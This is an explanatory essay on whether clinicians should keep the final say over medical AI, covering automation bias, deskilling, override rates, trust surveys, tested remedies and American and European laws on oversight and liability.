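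In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why monitoring a machine is harder than it sounds. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is often when the task is hardest. But people can't watch for long when almost nothing happens, and their skill fades without practice. If the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good way to check those decisions one by one. Bainbridge considered this an impossible job. In medicine, checking individual decisions becomes harder as AI improves.

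Mica Endsley, another human-factors researcher, studied what people lose when they only monitor. She called it situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment, she and Esin Kiris had people solve navigation problems with an expert system that later failed. People with less situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working the problem out to passively receiving an answer.

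The doctor of the 79-year-old woman with pneumonia learned about the missing tablets in a conversation. If the doctor had that conversation because she was planning the discharge herself, software that drafts the order may remove her reason for having it. She could then still override the system, but she might not learn why she should.

Doctors have some advantages over pilots and power-station operators. They often have hours to reconsider a decision, and they can ask a colleague. But a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, whereas a pilot usually discovers a mistake within minutes.

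### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It differs from deference, which can be reasonable. The German students who preferred to rely on a well-tested tool, for example, had a reason to adopt its recommendations. A doctor shows automation bias if she follows a recommendation even though the notes in front of her contradict it.

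*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Before rating each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten of these supposed AI ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

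| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced readers resisted it better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The danger is probably smaller in practice, since a system that erred in 12 of 40 cases would be unlikely to stay in use, and no patient depended on the readers' answers in the study.

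An AI system can also mislead a doctor by flagging nothing. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and deliberately included a high share of AI errors, but it bears closely on the argument for clinician control, because readers found fewer of these cancers when part of their job was to catch what the AI had missed.

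Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's errors. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model's advice or ignore it. Physicians given advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given unaltered advice.

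Some of those 14 points may reflect good advice helping the other group. The trial had no third group working alone, so it can't show how much worse the errors made physicians perform than they would have unaided. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. But it does show that trained physicians who were free to reject the advice did not reliably reject the wrong parts.

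Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that false information worsens physicians' reasoning whatever its source, so the trial doesn't show that physicians are especially susceptible to errors from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports them. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent.

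The objection is a good one about the cause, but it does little to show that having the final say is a safeguard, because the patient is no safer if her doctor would have believed a wrong colleague too. It does affect the choice of remedy. If the trouble is how doctors take advice in general, teaching them about the particular failings of AI may not help much. A fault in widely used software can also reach thousands of doctors on the same day, while a colleague's mistaken belief misleads only the doctors who ask him.

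Evidence from real clinics is thinner and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which the researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. They tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and did hardly better than chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the output. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the researchers did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

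### Skill after exposure to AI

A doctor needs her own skill to catch an AI system's mistakes, and Bainbridge's argument implies that she will lose that skill. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent (226 of 795) of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) of those done without it in the three months after.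 The drop was 6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI over the same months. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors were also busier. Including procedures with AI, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths whether or not AI had been introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind,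 as before.

If the doctors did lose skill, regular practice without AI may not be enough to remedy it. They did 47 percent of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection in those procedures fell. A change of habit could also explain the drop. Doctors used to a prompt may look less carefully without one, even though they could still find the growth if they tried.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent.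 The gain that remained after the AI period disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. They concluded that AI had neither taught the doctors nor deskilled them.

This study is better designed in one respect, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases, but it isn't precise enough to settle the question. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after AI runs from about 23 to 31 percent, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also counted different things, and a doctor might lose the habit of spotting tiny growths while still finding larger ones. A commentary on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results "a reassuring signal".

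*'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), a study of oversight in British hospitals, raises the case of doctors who never acquire the skill, rather than those who once had it. Junior doctors learn to supervise by doing the work under supervision. If software takes over that work, patients may do as well today, but in 15 years the hospital will have senior doctors who are less able to notice when the software goes wrong.

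### What acute-care clinicians say about trust

Clinicians see some of these dangers. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff from intensive care and emergency departments at one American health system in early 2025. Forty-five (79 percent) agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. The same number said understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust in it. Only 27 (47 percent) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

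Darla and colleagues infer from the last two figures that trust depends on transparency. They may be right, but more trust is useful only when the recommendations are correct. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust but also lead them to trust wrong recommendations too much. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and they may not reflect how the system reached it. A doctor can therefore feel that she understands a recommendation without being any better at telling whether it is correct.

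Respondents also trusted AI less the sicker the patient was. Three-quarters would trust it for a stable patient on a ward, 47 percent for one who was getting worse and 44 percent for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Caution makes sense when an error could kill, but a doctor with a collapsing patient has the least time to check a recommendation. She may have to choose between following advice she distrusts and ignoring advice that could help.

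In interviews with 11 of these clinicians, Darla and colleagues showed pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred the alert that let them choose whether to look at the recommendation, and eight preferred one that did not mention AI. Each pair differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to know which difference mattered to them. Neither preference obviously improves control. An alert that a doctor has to open won't help her with a problem she hasn't thought of, and a doctor who doesn't know that a recommendation came from AI can't allow for the mistakes AI tends to make. Because the clinicians were responding to mock-ups and imagined cases, their answers indicate what they would accept but not how well they would supervise.

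### What an override rate can show

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians reject a system's advice. In older studies, clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of medication alerts, which warn a doctor about a drug interaction or an allergy as she prescribes. Some people take such figures to mean that doctors are stubborn, and others that doctors are rightly ignoring bad software.

The override rate alone doesn't support either view. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 point to a real danger, and each overrides 900. The first acts on exactly the 100 that matter. The second acts on 100 chosen at random, so she catches about 10 of the dangerous ones and dismisses about 90. Both have an override rate of 90 percent, so telling them apart requires checking which alerts were right.

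When a system performs poorly, almost any response to it can look sensible. Sánchez describes an independent test of a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 88 percent of its alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88 percent of the time while ignoring every true warning. The program also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Giving doctors the final say couldn't protect those patients, because there was no recommendation to override. American hospitals had used the program in routine care without anyone recognising how badly it performed, since a doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out the program's overall error rate.

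A low override rate is just as ambiguous. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three hypothetical clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a patient with heart failure on a guideline-supported drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training has never started this drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts by default, as she does with 95 percent of recommendations. Only the first clinician's response provides much evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

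Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types. The last column of the table applies these types to the argument that clinicians should have control because they know more.

| Type | Their example | Does the clinician know something the system lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she isn't taking her tablets | Yes |
| Judgement | A doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Not a new fact, but perhaps a better reading of one |
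| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | No |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | No |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug | No, she lacks experience that she needs |

Payment also matters. If the clinic earns a fee for each visit, referring the patient to a cardiologist brings in money and shifts the risk to someone else. If an insurer pays for good results, the clinic gains by starting the drug promptly. A clinician with the same patient and the same information might override the recommendation under one contract and accept it under the other.

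Singh and colleagues warn that software could learn the wrong thing from overrides. If 35 of 50 doctors reject a drug because they are unsure how to start it, the system may stop recommending the drug, even though the doctors needed help starting it. Singh and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's skill alongside the quality of the advice. They work for a company that operates under results-based contracts, and they present no test of the method. Clinicians also don't label their overrides by type, so the system would have to infer the type. The proposed formula also lets the value of a treatment depend on the contract. This may predict what clinicians do, but a patient would object if her best treatment depended on how her clinic was paid.

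*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. A hospital could check whether its doctors are supervising AI well by having other clinicians judge a sample of overrides and a sample of acceptances without knowing what the AI advised.

### What clinicians need in order to use their knowledge

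A doctor who claims control because she knows something the system lacks needs to see which facts it used, which is a smaller request than asking it to explain its reasoning. If the discharge screen lists temperature, oxygen, blood tests and age, the 79-year-old woman's doctor can see that it includes nothing about the patient's home. The doctor also needs a way to enter the missing fact and have the system take it into account. Otherwise she can only accept advice that ignores the tablets or reject it altogether.

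The system should state its uncertainty accurately. If it reports 90 percent confidence, it should be right about nine times out of ten. A doctor could then focus on the doubtful cases. But the system's confidence covers only what it has data on. It might be 98 percent sure that the woman can go home, which would be accurate for patients who have their antibiotics, but have no data on whether she has hers.

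Time is the condition hospitals are most likely to leave out, because they often adopt AI in order to save time. When a summary makes an unusual patient look ordinary, a doctor has to read the notes or talk to someone to discover the exception. She also needs to keep the skill to judge what she finds, and the colonoscopy studies don't yet show how much unaided practice that takes. According to Budzyń and colleagues, a pooled analysis of 20 trials found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so each day of practice without it probably leaves some current patients with growths that doctors would have found using AI.

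### What clinicians need in order to answer for the decision

A doctor who claims control because she has to answer for the result needs to be able to refuse the software's recommendation. Software can make refusal harder without forbidding it, for example by letting her accept with one click but requiring a form, a typed reason and a senior colleague's approval to refuse. Rank can also make refusal harder. Morgan and colleagues describe how junior doctors hesitate to question a senior's plan even when they have relevant facts. If the consultant is known to like the system, a junior doctor may feel that overriding it means contradicting him.

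She also needs to know that a justified override won't count against her. Reviewers should judge it by what she could have known at the time, because patients sometimes do badly after a sound override and well after a careless one. A hospital that ranks doctors by how often they agree with the software penalises good and bad overrides alike. She will also have in mind how courts treat doctors who supervise badly, though that is a separate matter.

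A say in choosing the tool is part of this control because a doctor can't fairly answer for a poor system that she was made to use and couldn't inspect. The issue is also practical, since clinicians told Darla and colleagues about systems that arrived with little or no explanation, and 12 of the 22 respondents who had used AI named insufficient training as a barrier. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study pooled results, often over days or weeks, and can retrain or redesign the system. Doctors could not have found the sepsis program's error rate at the bedside, however careful they were. Doctors who want to answer for such a tool need access to the pooled results and some power to have it switched off.

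### Where the two sets of conditions conflict

A doctor who must approve every decision may have too little attention left to use what she knows. Suppose she has an hour to review 30 discharge orders, or two minutes for each. If it takes six minutes to find out whether a patient is an exception, she can do that properly for only ten of them. If the hospital let the software release the 20 most routine orders, she would have six minutes for each of the other ten, and could properly check more orders than if she spent two minutes on all 30.

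The risk is that the woman without tablets is among the 20, since nothing in her record marks her as unusual. A doctor who spent two minutes on that record probably wouldn't have saved her either. A nurse who asks every patient how they will get their medicines might save her, and so might a doctor who checks a few randomly chosen routine cases each day.

Breast screening provides some evidence that results can improve with fewer human checks. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, compared the usual two readings of each mammogram with AI-supported reading, in which a second radiologist read mainly the scans that the AI rated as high risk. With AI support, radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. A radiologist still looked at every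 scan, so the trial supports moving radiologists' attention to where it is most useful but doesn't show that patients would be safe without it.

Accountability seems to require a doctor to explain why she overrode the system, and several of the Ghent physicians wanted such a rule. But if only refusals need a reason, accepting is always less work, and a busy doctor will do it more often. Sánchez endorses the ethicist Daniel Sokol's proposal that clinicians record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one. This removes the incentive to accept but adds paperwork, which again takes time from patients. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision would take less time.

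### Tests of remedies

The most direct remedy from Endsley's work is to make doctors form their own view before they see the AI's advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 laypeople to make meals lower in carbohydrate with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these people followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. They still followed much of it, and participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

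Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's advice might cling to their answer, but one study found them willing to change their minds. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had fifty American physicians watch a video of an actor with chest pain, answer questions about the case, and then reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4. Their decisions became more accurate. Since nobody saw the advice first, the study can't show whether the order made a difference. Answering first is also hard with some newer tools. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a test of software that offers suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, before she has an opinion to record.

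Another approach is to warn the doctor when advice looks doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave all 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, again with serious errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green light. The light showed the average rating three other language models had given the advice. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

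That is a worthwhile gain from an inexpensive tool, but the trial may overstate how well the traffic light works. Researchers wrote the errors into otherwise sound advice, and a model that would not have made such an error itself can easily spot it. When a language model makes an error unprompted, others trained on similar text may make the same one and show green. They would also show green for the woman with pneumonia, because nobody would have told them about the pharmacy. A doctor who checks the advice only when the light is red is relying on these three models instead of the one that gave the advice.

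In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza are testing a design that shows clinicians and medical students two competing diagnoses, each with an argument for it, and leaves them to decide without a single recommendation. In one version, one system presents both diagnoses. In the other, two systems argue against each other. The researchers had not finished collecting data when they described the study. They measure accuracy and how far participants felt steered by the system, felt that the decision was their own and felt responsible for it. Those feelings matter to clinicians who demand control because of their role, but they have to be read alongside the accuracy scores, because a doctor can feel that a decision is entirely hers even when two persuasive arguments have led her to the wrong one.

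## How law and liability assign the final say

A law can give clinicians the final say because of what they know or because of their role. The same question can be used to sort laws and clinicians' own reasons. If a rule would lose its purpose once an AI system had all the clinician's information and made better decisions, it is knowledge-based. Otherwise, it is at least partly role-based, unless it protects something else, such as jobs.

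### The American test of whether a professional can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
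2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is knowledge-based, because it depends on whether the professional can find out the basis for a recommendation and judge it for herself. Under the FDA's current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the developer should describe the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for a professional to judge whether they fit her patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. If the discharge software had displayed "home circumstances: not recorded", the doctor of the 79-year-old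 woman with pneumonia would have had a reason to ask about them. But many of the doctors interviewed in Singapore didn't think about a system's data unprompted, so a description in the labelling may not be enough.

The criteria determine which software the FDA examines, but they don't give the doctor any legal power over the decision. Software that fails them can still reach hospitals under the rules for devices, which often require FDA review before sale. When software meets the criteria, the doctor's check takes the place of the agency's. If she is too busy to make it, the recommendation may affect a patient before anyone outside the company has tested it.

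The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent, critical decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. The agency cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act quickly.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 6 January version with the 2022 guidance. Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a calculator that predicts future heart trouble from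 weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same calculator would still be subject to the device rules if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA hasn't conceded that such software meets the third criterion, so it could start enforcing the rules again without a change in the law.

The agency also expects less detailed disclosure than before. Developers can summarise their general approach and put the most relevant information first. Gonzalez and Newberger think companies with complex or secret algorithms will welcome this. A doctor is more likely to read a short summary, but learning that a score comes from "statistical modelling" won't help her see whether her patient is an exception.

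The FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach to such software stays the same, and that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical". The move is logical because urgency affects whether a professional can check a recommendation, not whether the software gives one.

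On the whole, the revision lets more software reach doctors with the doctors' own review as the main safeguard. The FDA issued it without asking for public comment, and Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. The experiments on automation bias give reason to share their concern.

### The European oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires developers to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things:

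- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The first three abilities concern knowledge, and the last two are powers. The duty is mostly knowledge-based because its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and overrides that left patients less safe would defeat its main purpose.

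Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", who need not be doctors, though a separate article requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on an identification, with some exceptions, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For medical systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but not that they approve each output. A hospital that let software discharge certain patients unattended might therefore comply if trained staff monitored the software and could stop it.

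The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty will be hard to enforce. It also objects that the Act places the duty on the developer, although the bias also depends on where and how a system is used. For example, only the hospital can decide how much time a doctor has for each discharge order, and a developer's on-screen warning doesn't change that.

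None of this applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but delayed the rules for high-risk systems, by 12 months in the case of medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in other listed fields, such as employment.

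The duty may also change before it applies. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the Act's overlapping requirements can be limited. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the Commission has separately proposed revising device law to make it the primary framework for medical AI. A hospital planning for 2028 can't yet be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to its diagnostic software.

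### Laws that reserve decisions or protect overrides

American states have legislated faster. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025) counted more than 250 bills on AI in health care in 47 states by 11 October 2025, and 33 of the bills had become law.

California passed one of the broadest such laws, Assembly Bill 1979, in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise "independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

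The first duty could rest on either kind of reason, since a doctor may need independent judgement to use what she knows or to answer for the result. The ban on independent AI is harder to justify by knowledge alone, because software can't hold a licence and the ban would therefore apply even to software that made better decisions than any doctor. One could defend the ban as a precaution until better evidence arrives, but it would remain in force after that unless a legislature changed which functions need a licence.

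Some support for the bill came from concern about jobs. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. The union's members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI the week the report came out. Its president told the Mercury News that nurses fear that managers are replacing their work with AI and that this harms patients. *加州新法* ("New California Law"), an article in the Chinese-language World Journal, relays her remarks and adds that neither the union nor the office of the bill's author gave an example of AI now in use that the law would ban.

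The California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 doctors, opposed earlier versions of the bill because it thought they would ban AI tools too broadly. It became neutral after the bill's author narrowed the wording. A law written to protect doctors' judgement can also limit their freedom to rely on tools they trust, which is part of their professional autonomy.

Newsom vetoed a companion measure, Assembly Bill 2575, that dealt with overrides more directly. According to a California Legislature analysis, one version barred employers from retaliating against health workers who override the technology when, in their professional judgement, this is right for the patient. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the same protection for workers who comply with the technology. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom praised the bill's goals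 and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a similar federal bill, the *Right to Override Act*, on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would require employers to allow timely overrides, train staff and set up an AI committee that includes workers. It would also restrict the sharing of override data that identify individual clinicians. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the president of National Nurses United supported the bill because she wants nurses to be able to override predictions that conflict with their "clinical knowledge as to what is best for our patients". The World Medical Association, by contrast, reserves final authority for physicians.

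Unions have also bargained for protection. The New York State Nurses Association listed safeguards on AI among the gains in the contracts that ended its hospital strike in early 2026. Such a contract covers only the employers that sign it, but a union can enforce it without waiting for a legislature.

A 2026 Colorado law on health insurance requires a human decision only when an error would hurt the patient. AI may speed up approvals, but a qualified human must make the final decision to deny coverage, according to EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, a release by the bill's sponsors. Denials must also reflect the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data, a requirement that matches Gordon Allport's old objection to statistical prediction. One sponsor called it "inhumane" to let a machine make such decisions, an objection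 that appeals to the patient's dignity and would apply even to accurate denials.

Psychotherapy has attracted the strictest rules. A second Colorado law prohibits AI from independently providing therapy and limits clinicians' use of it to administrative tasks, according to its sponsors in EIN Presswire's *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*. Illinois has barred AI from any direct therapeutic communication with clients since August 2025, Manatt Health reports. The Colorado sponsors cite research in which language models responded badly to people with mental illness, a problem that better models could fix. They also say that no algorithm can replace human connection. If connection is part of the treatment, a human therapist is still needed however good the model's advice is.

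### Where AI may already act alone

Elsewhere, authorities have let AI act without a clinician's approval of each decision. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention a skin cancer system that can work autonomously and was approved by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's health service on which technologies to use. The system, DERM, analyses magnified photographs of moles and can clear a harmless one without a dermatologist's review. NICE approved it on the condition that hospitals collect more evidence. A dermatologist who looks only at the same photograph has little private knowledge to add, so the knowledge-based reason for requiring her approval is weak.

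In 2025 the FDA cleared a system that adjusts a patient's insulin dose within limits set by a clinician. The clinician no longer approves each dose, but she can use her knowledge of the patient when she sets the limits in advance. For example, she can set a lower maximum for a patient who lives alone and might not wake up if their blood sugar fell at night. The system then needs only blood sugar readings to calculate each day's doses.

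Utah went further in January 2026 with a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Politico, it covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the software works on its own. Even if the doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how many a busy doctor would make with the same requests.

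Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the system, so an injured patient would have someone to claim against even though no doctor had signed the prescription. California's new law appears to forbid such a service in the state's clinics, since the World Journal gives prescribing as an example of what AI may not do independently. It is less clear how the law would treat the insulin system, because a dose within limits set by a clinician may not count as independent.

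In *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, Stewart (2025) describes a congressional bill that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. She reports that doctors who study AI want more research first. Under the bill, authority to prescribe would depend partly on the FDA's assessment rather than on a professional licence. This is close to treating the final say as a question of knowledge.

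### Expecting the blame

Many clinicians demand control because they expect to be held liable for the decision whatever the AI recommends. They argue that it is unfair to hold someone liable for a decision she couldn't change, so the clinician must have the power to change it.

The fullest study of this worry is the British project Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), reported in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter, Habli et al., 2025). Clinicians from the National Health Service (NHS) held mock consultations with actors. Those in diabetes care had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean section. Each clinician took three cases, each under a different consultation model chosen at random from six. One model had no AI. In others, a simulated AI tool gave only information, gave a recommendation with or without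 supporting details, or talked to the patient beforehand.

Clinicians generally preferred the tool that gave them information, such as the risk that the womb would tear, without recommending what to do. Some gave knowledge-based reasons. One obstetric participant said the recommendation didn't account for the trauma of the patient's last delivery, and others disliked a black-and-white answer to a complicated question. Clinicians and actors also agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. One diabetes specialist was unwilling to put "my GMC registration on the line" (their General Medical Council licence to practise) for the model's statistics.

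The project's team fears that clinicians will become "liability sinks", meaning that a clinician at the end of the chain can draw blame away from the people who designed, sold and bought the system. A company might require a doctor's approval as a final checkpoint without giving her any practical way to check the output. She would then formally have the control that the three-step argument demands, and this would make her look more blameworthy even though she couldn't use it.

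Lawton and colleagues make seven recommendations:

1. AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations, until the law on product liability changes.
2. Governments should revise that law before hospitals use tools that recommend treatment.
3. Companies should give clinicians enough training and information to accept responsibility for using a tool.
4. Nobody should treat AI as a senior colleague to whom clinicians defer.
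5. Clinicians should decide, with guidance, whether to tell patients about the AI.
6. Developers should design tools with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should give neither too much information nor too little.

The first recommendation protects clinicians better than it protects patients. If a doctor rejects the AI's recommendation and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask her why. If the AI makes no recommendation, she avoids that question but loses advice that might have been right. Information can steer a doctor too, since a high risk of a torn womb displayed in red is hard to distinguish from advice to operate. Actors played the patients, so the consultations couldn't show which model leads to better health. The funder was the charitable foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims. Its members' interests may help explain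 why the first recommendation concerns liability.

Leaving disclosure to the clinician's discretion also conflicts with the World Medical Association's view that patients should be able to refuse AI where feasible, because patients can't refuse a tool they don't know about.

The clinicians are more certain about liability than the law justifies. In England, under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. The project therefore asked other clinicians to judge transcripts of the consultations, as a first indication of how the profession might judge a doctor who works with AI. Lawton and colleagues say the legal weight of an AI recommendation remains unclear.

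A 2021 American experiment suggests that doctors may attract less blame if they follow an AI's advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. They judged her less harshly if she had accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care than if she had rejected it. When the AI advised something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave her no similar protection. If real jurors think the same way, fear of blame gives doctors who want the final say some reason not to overrule the AI.

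### Moving liability to developers or hospitals

One can also reject the first step of the argument by making someone else liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that hospitals and clinics in California, as well as developers, will be responsible for how AI behaves in patient care.

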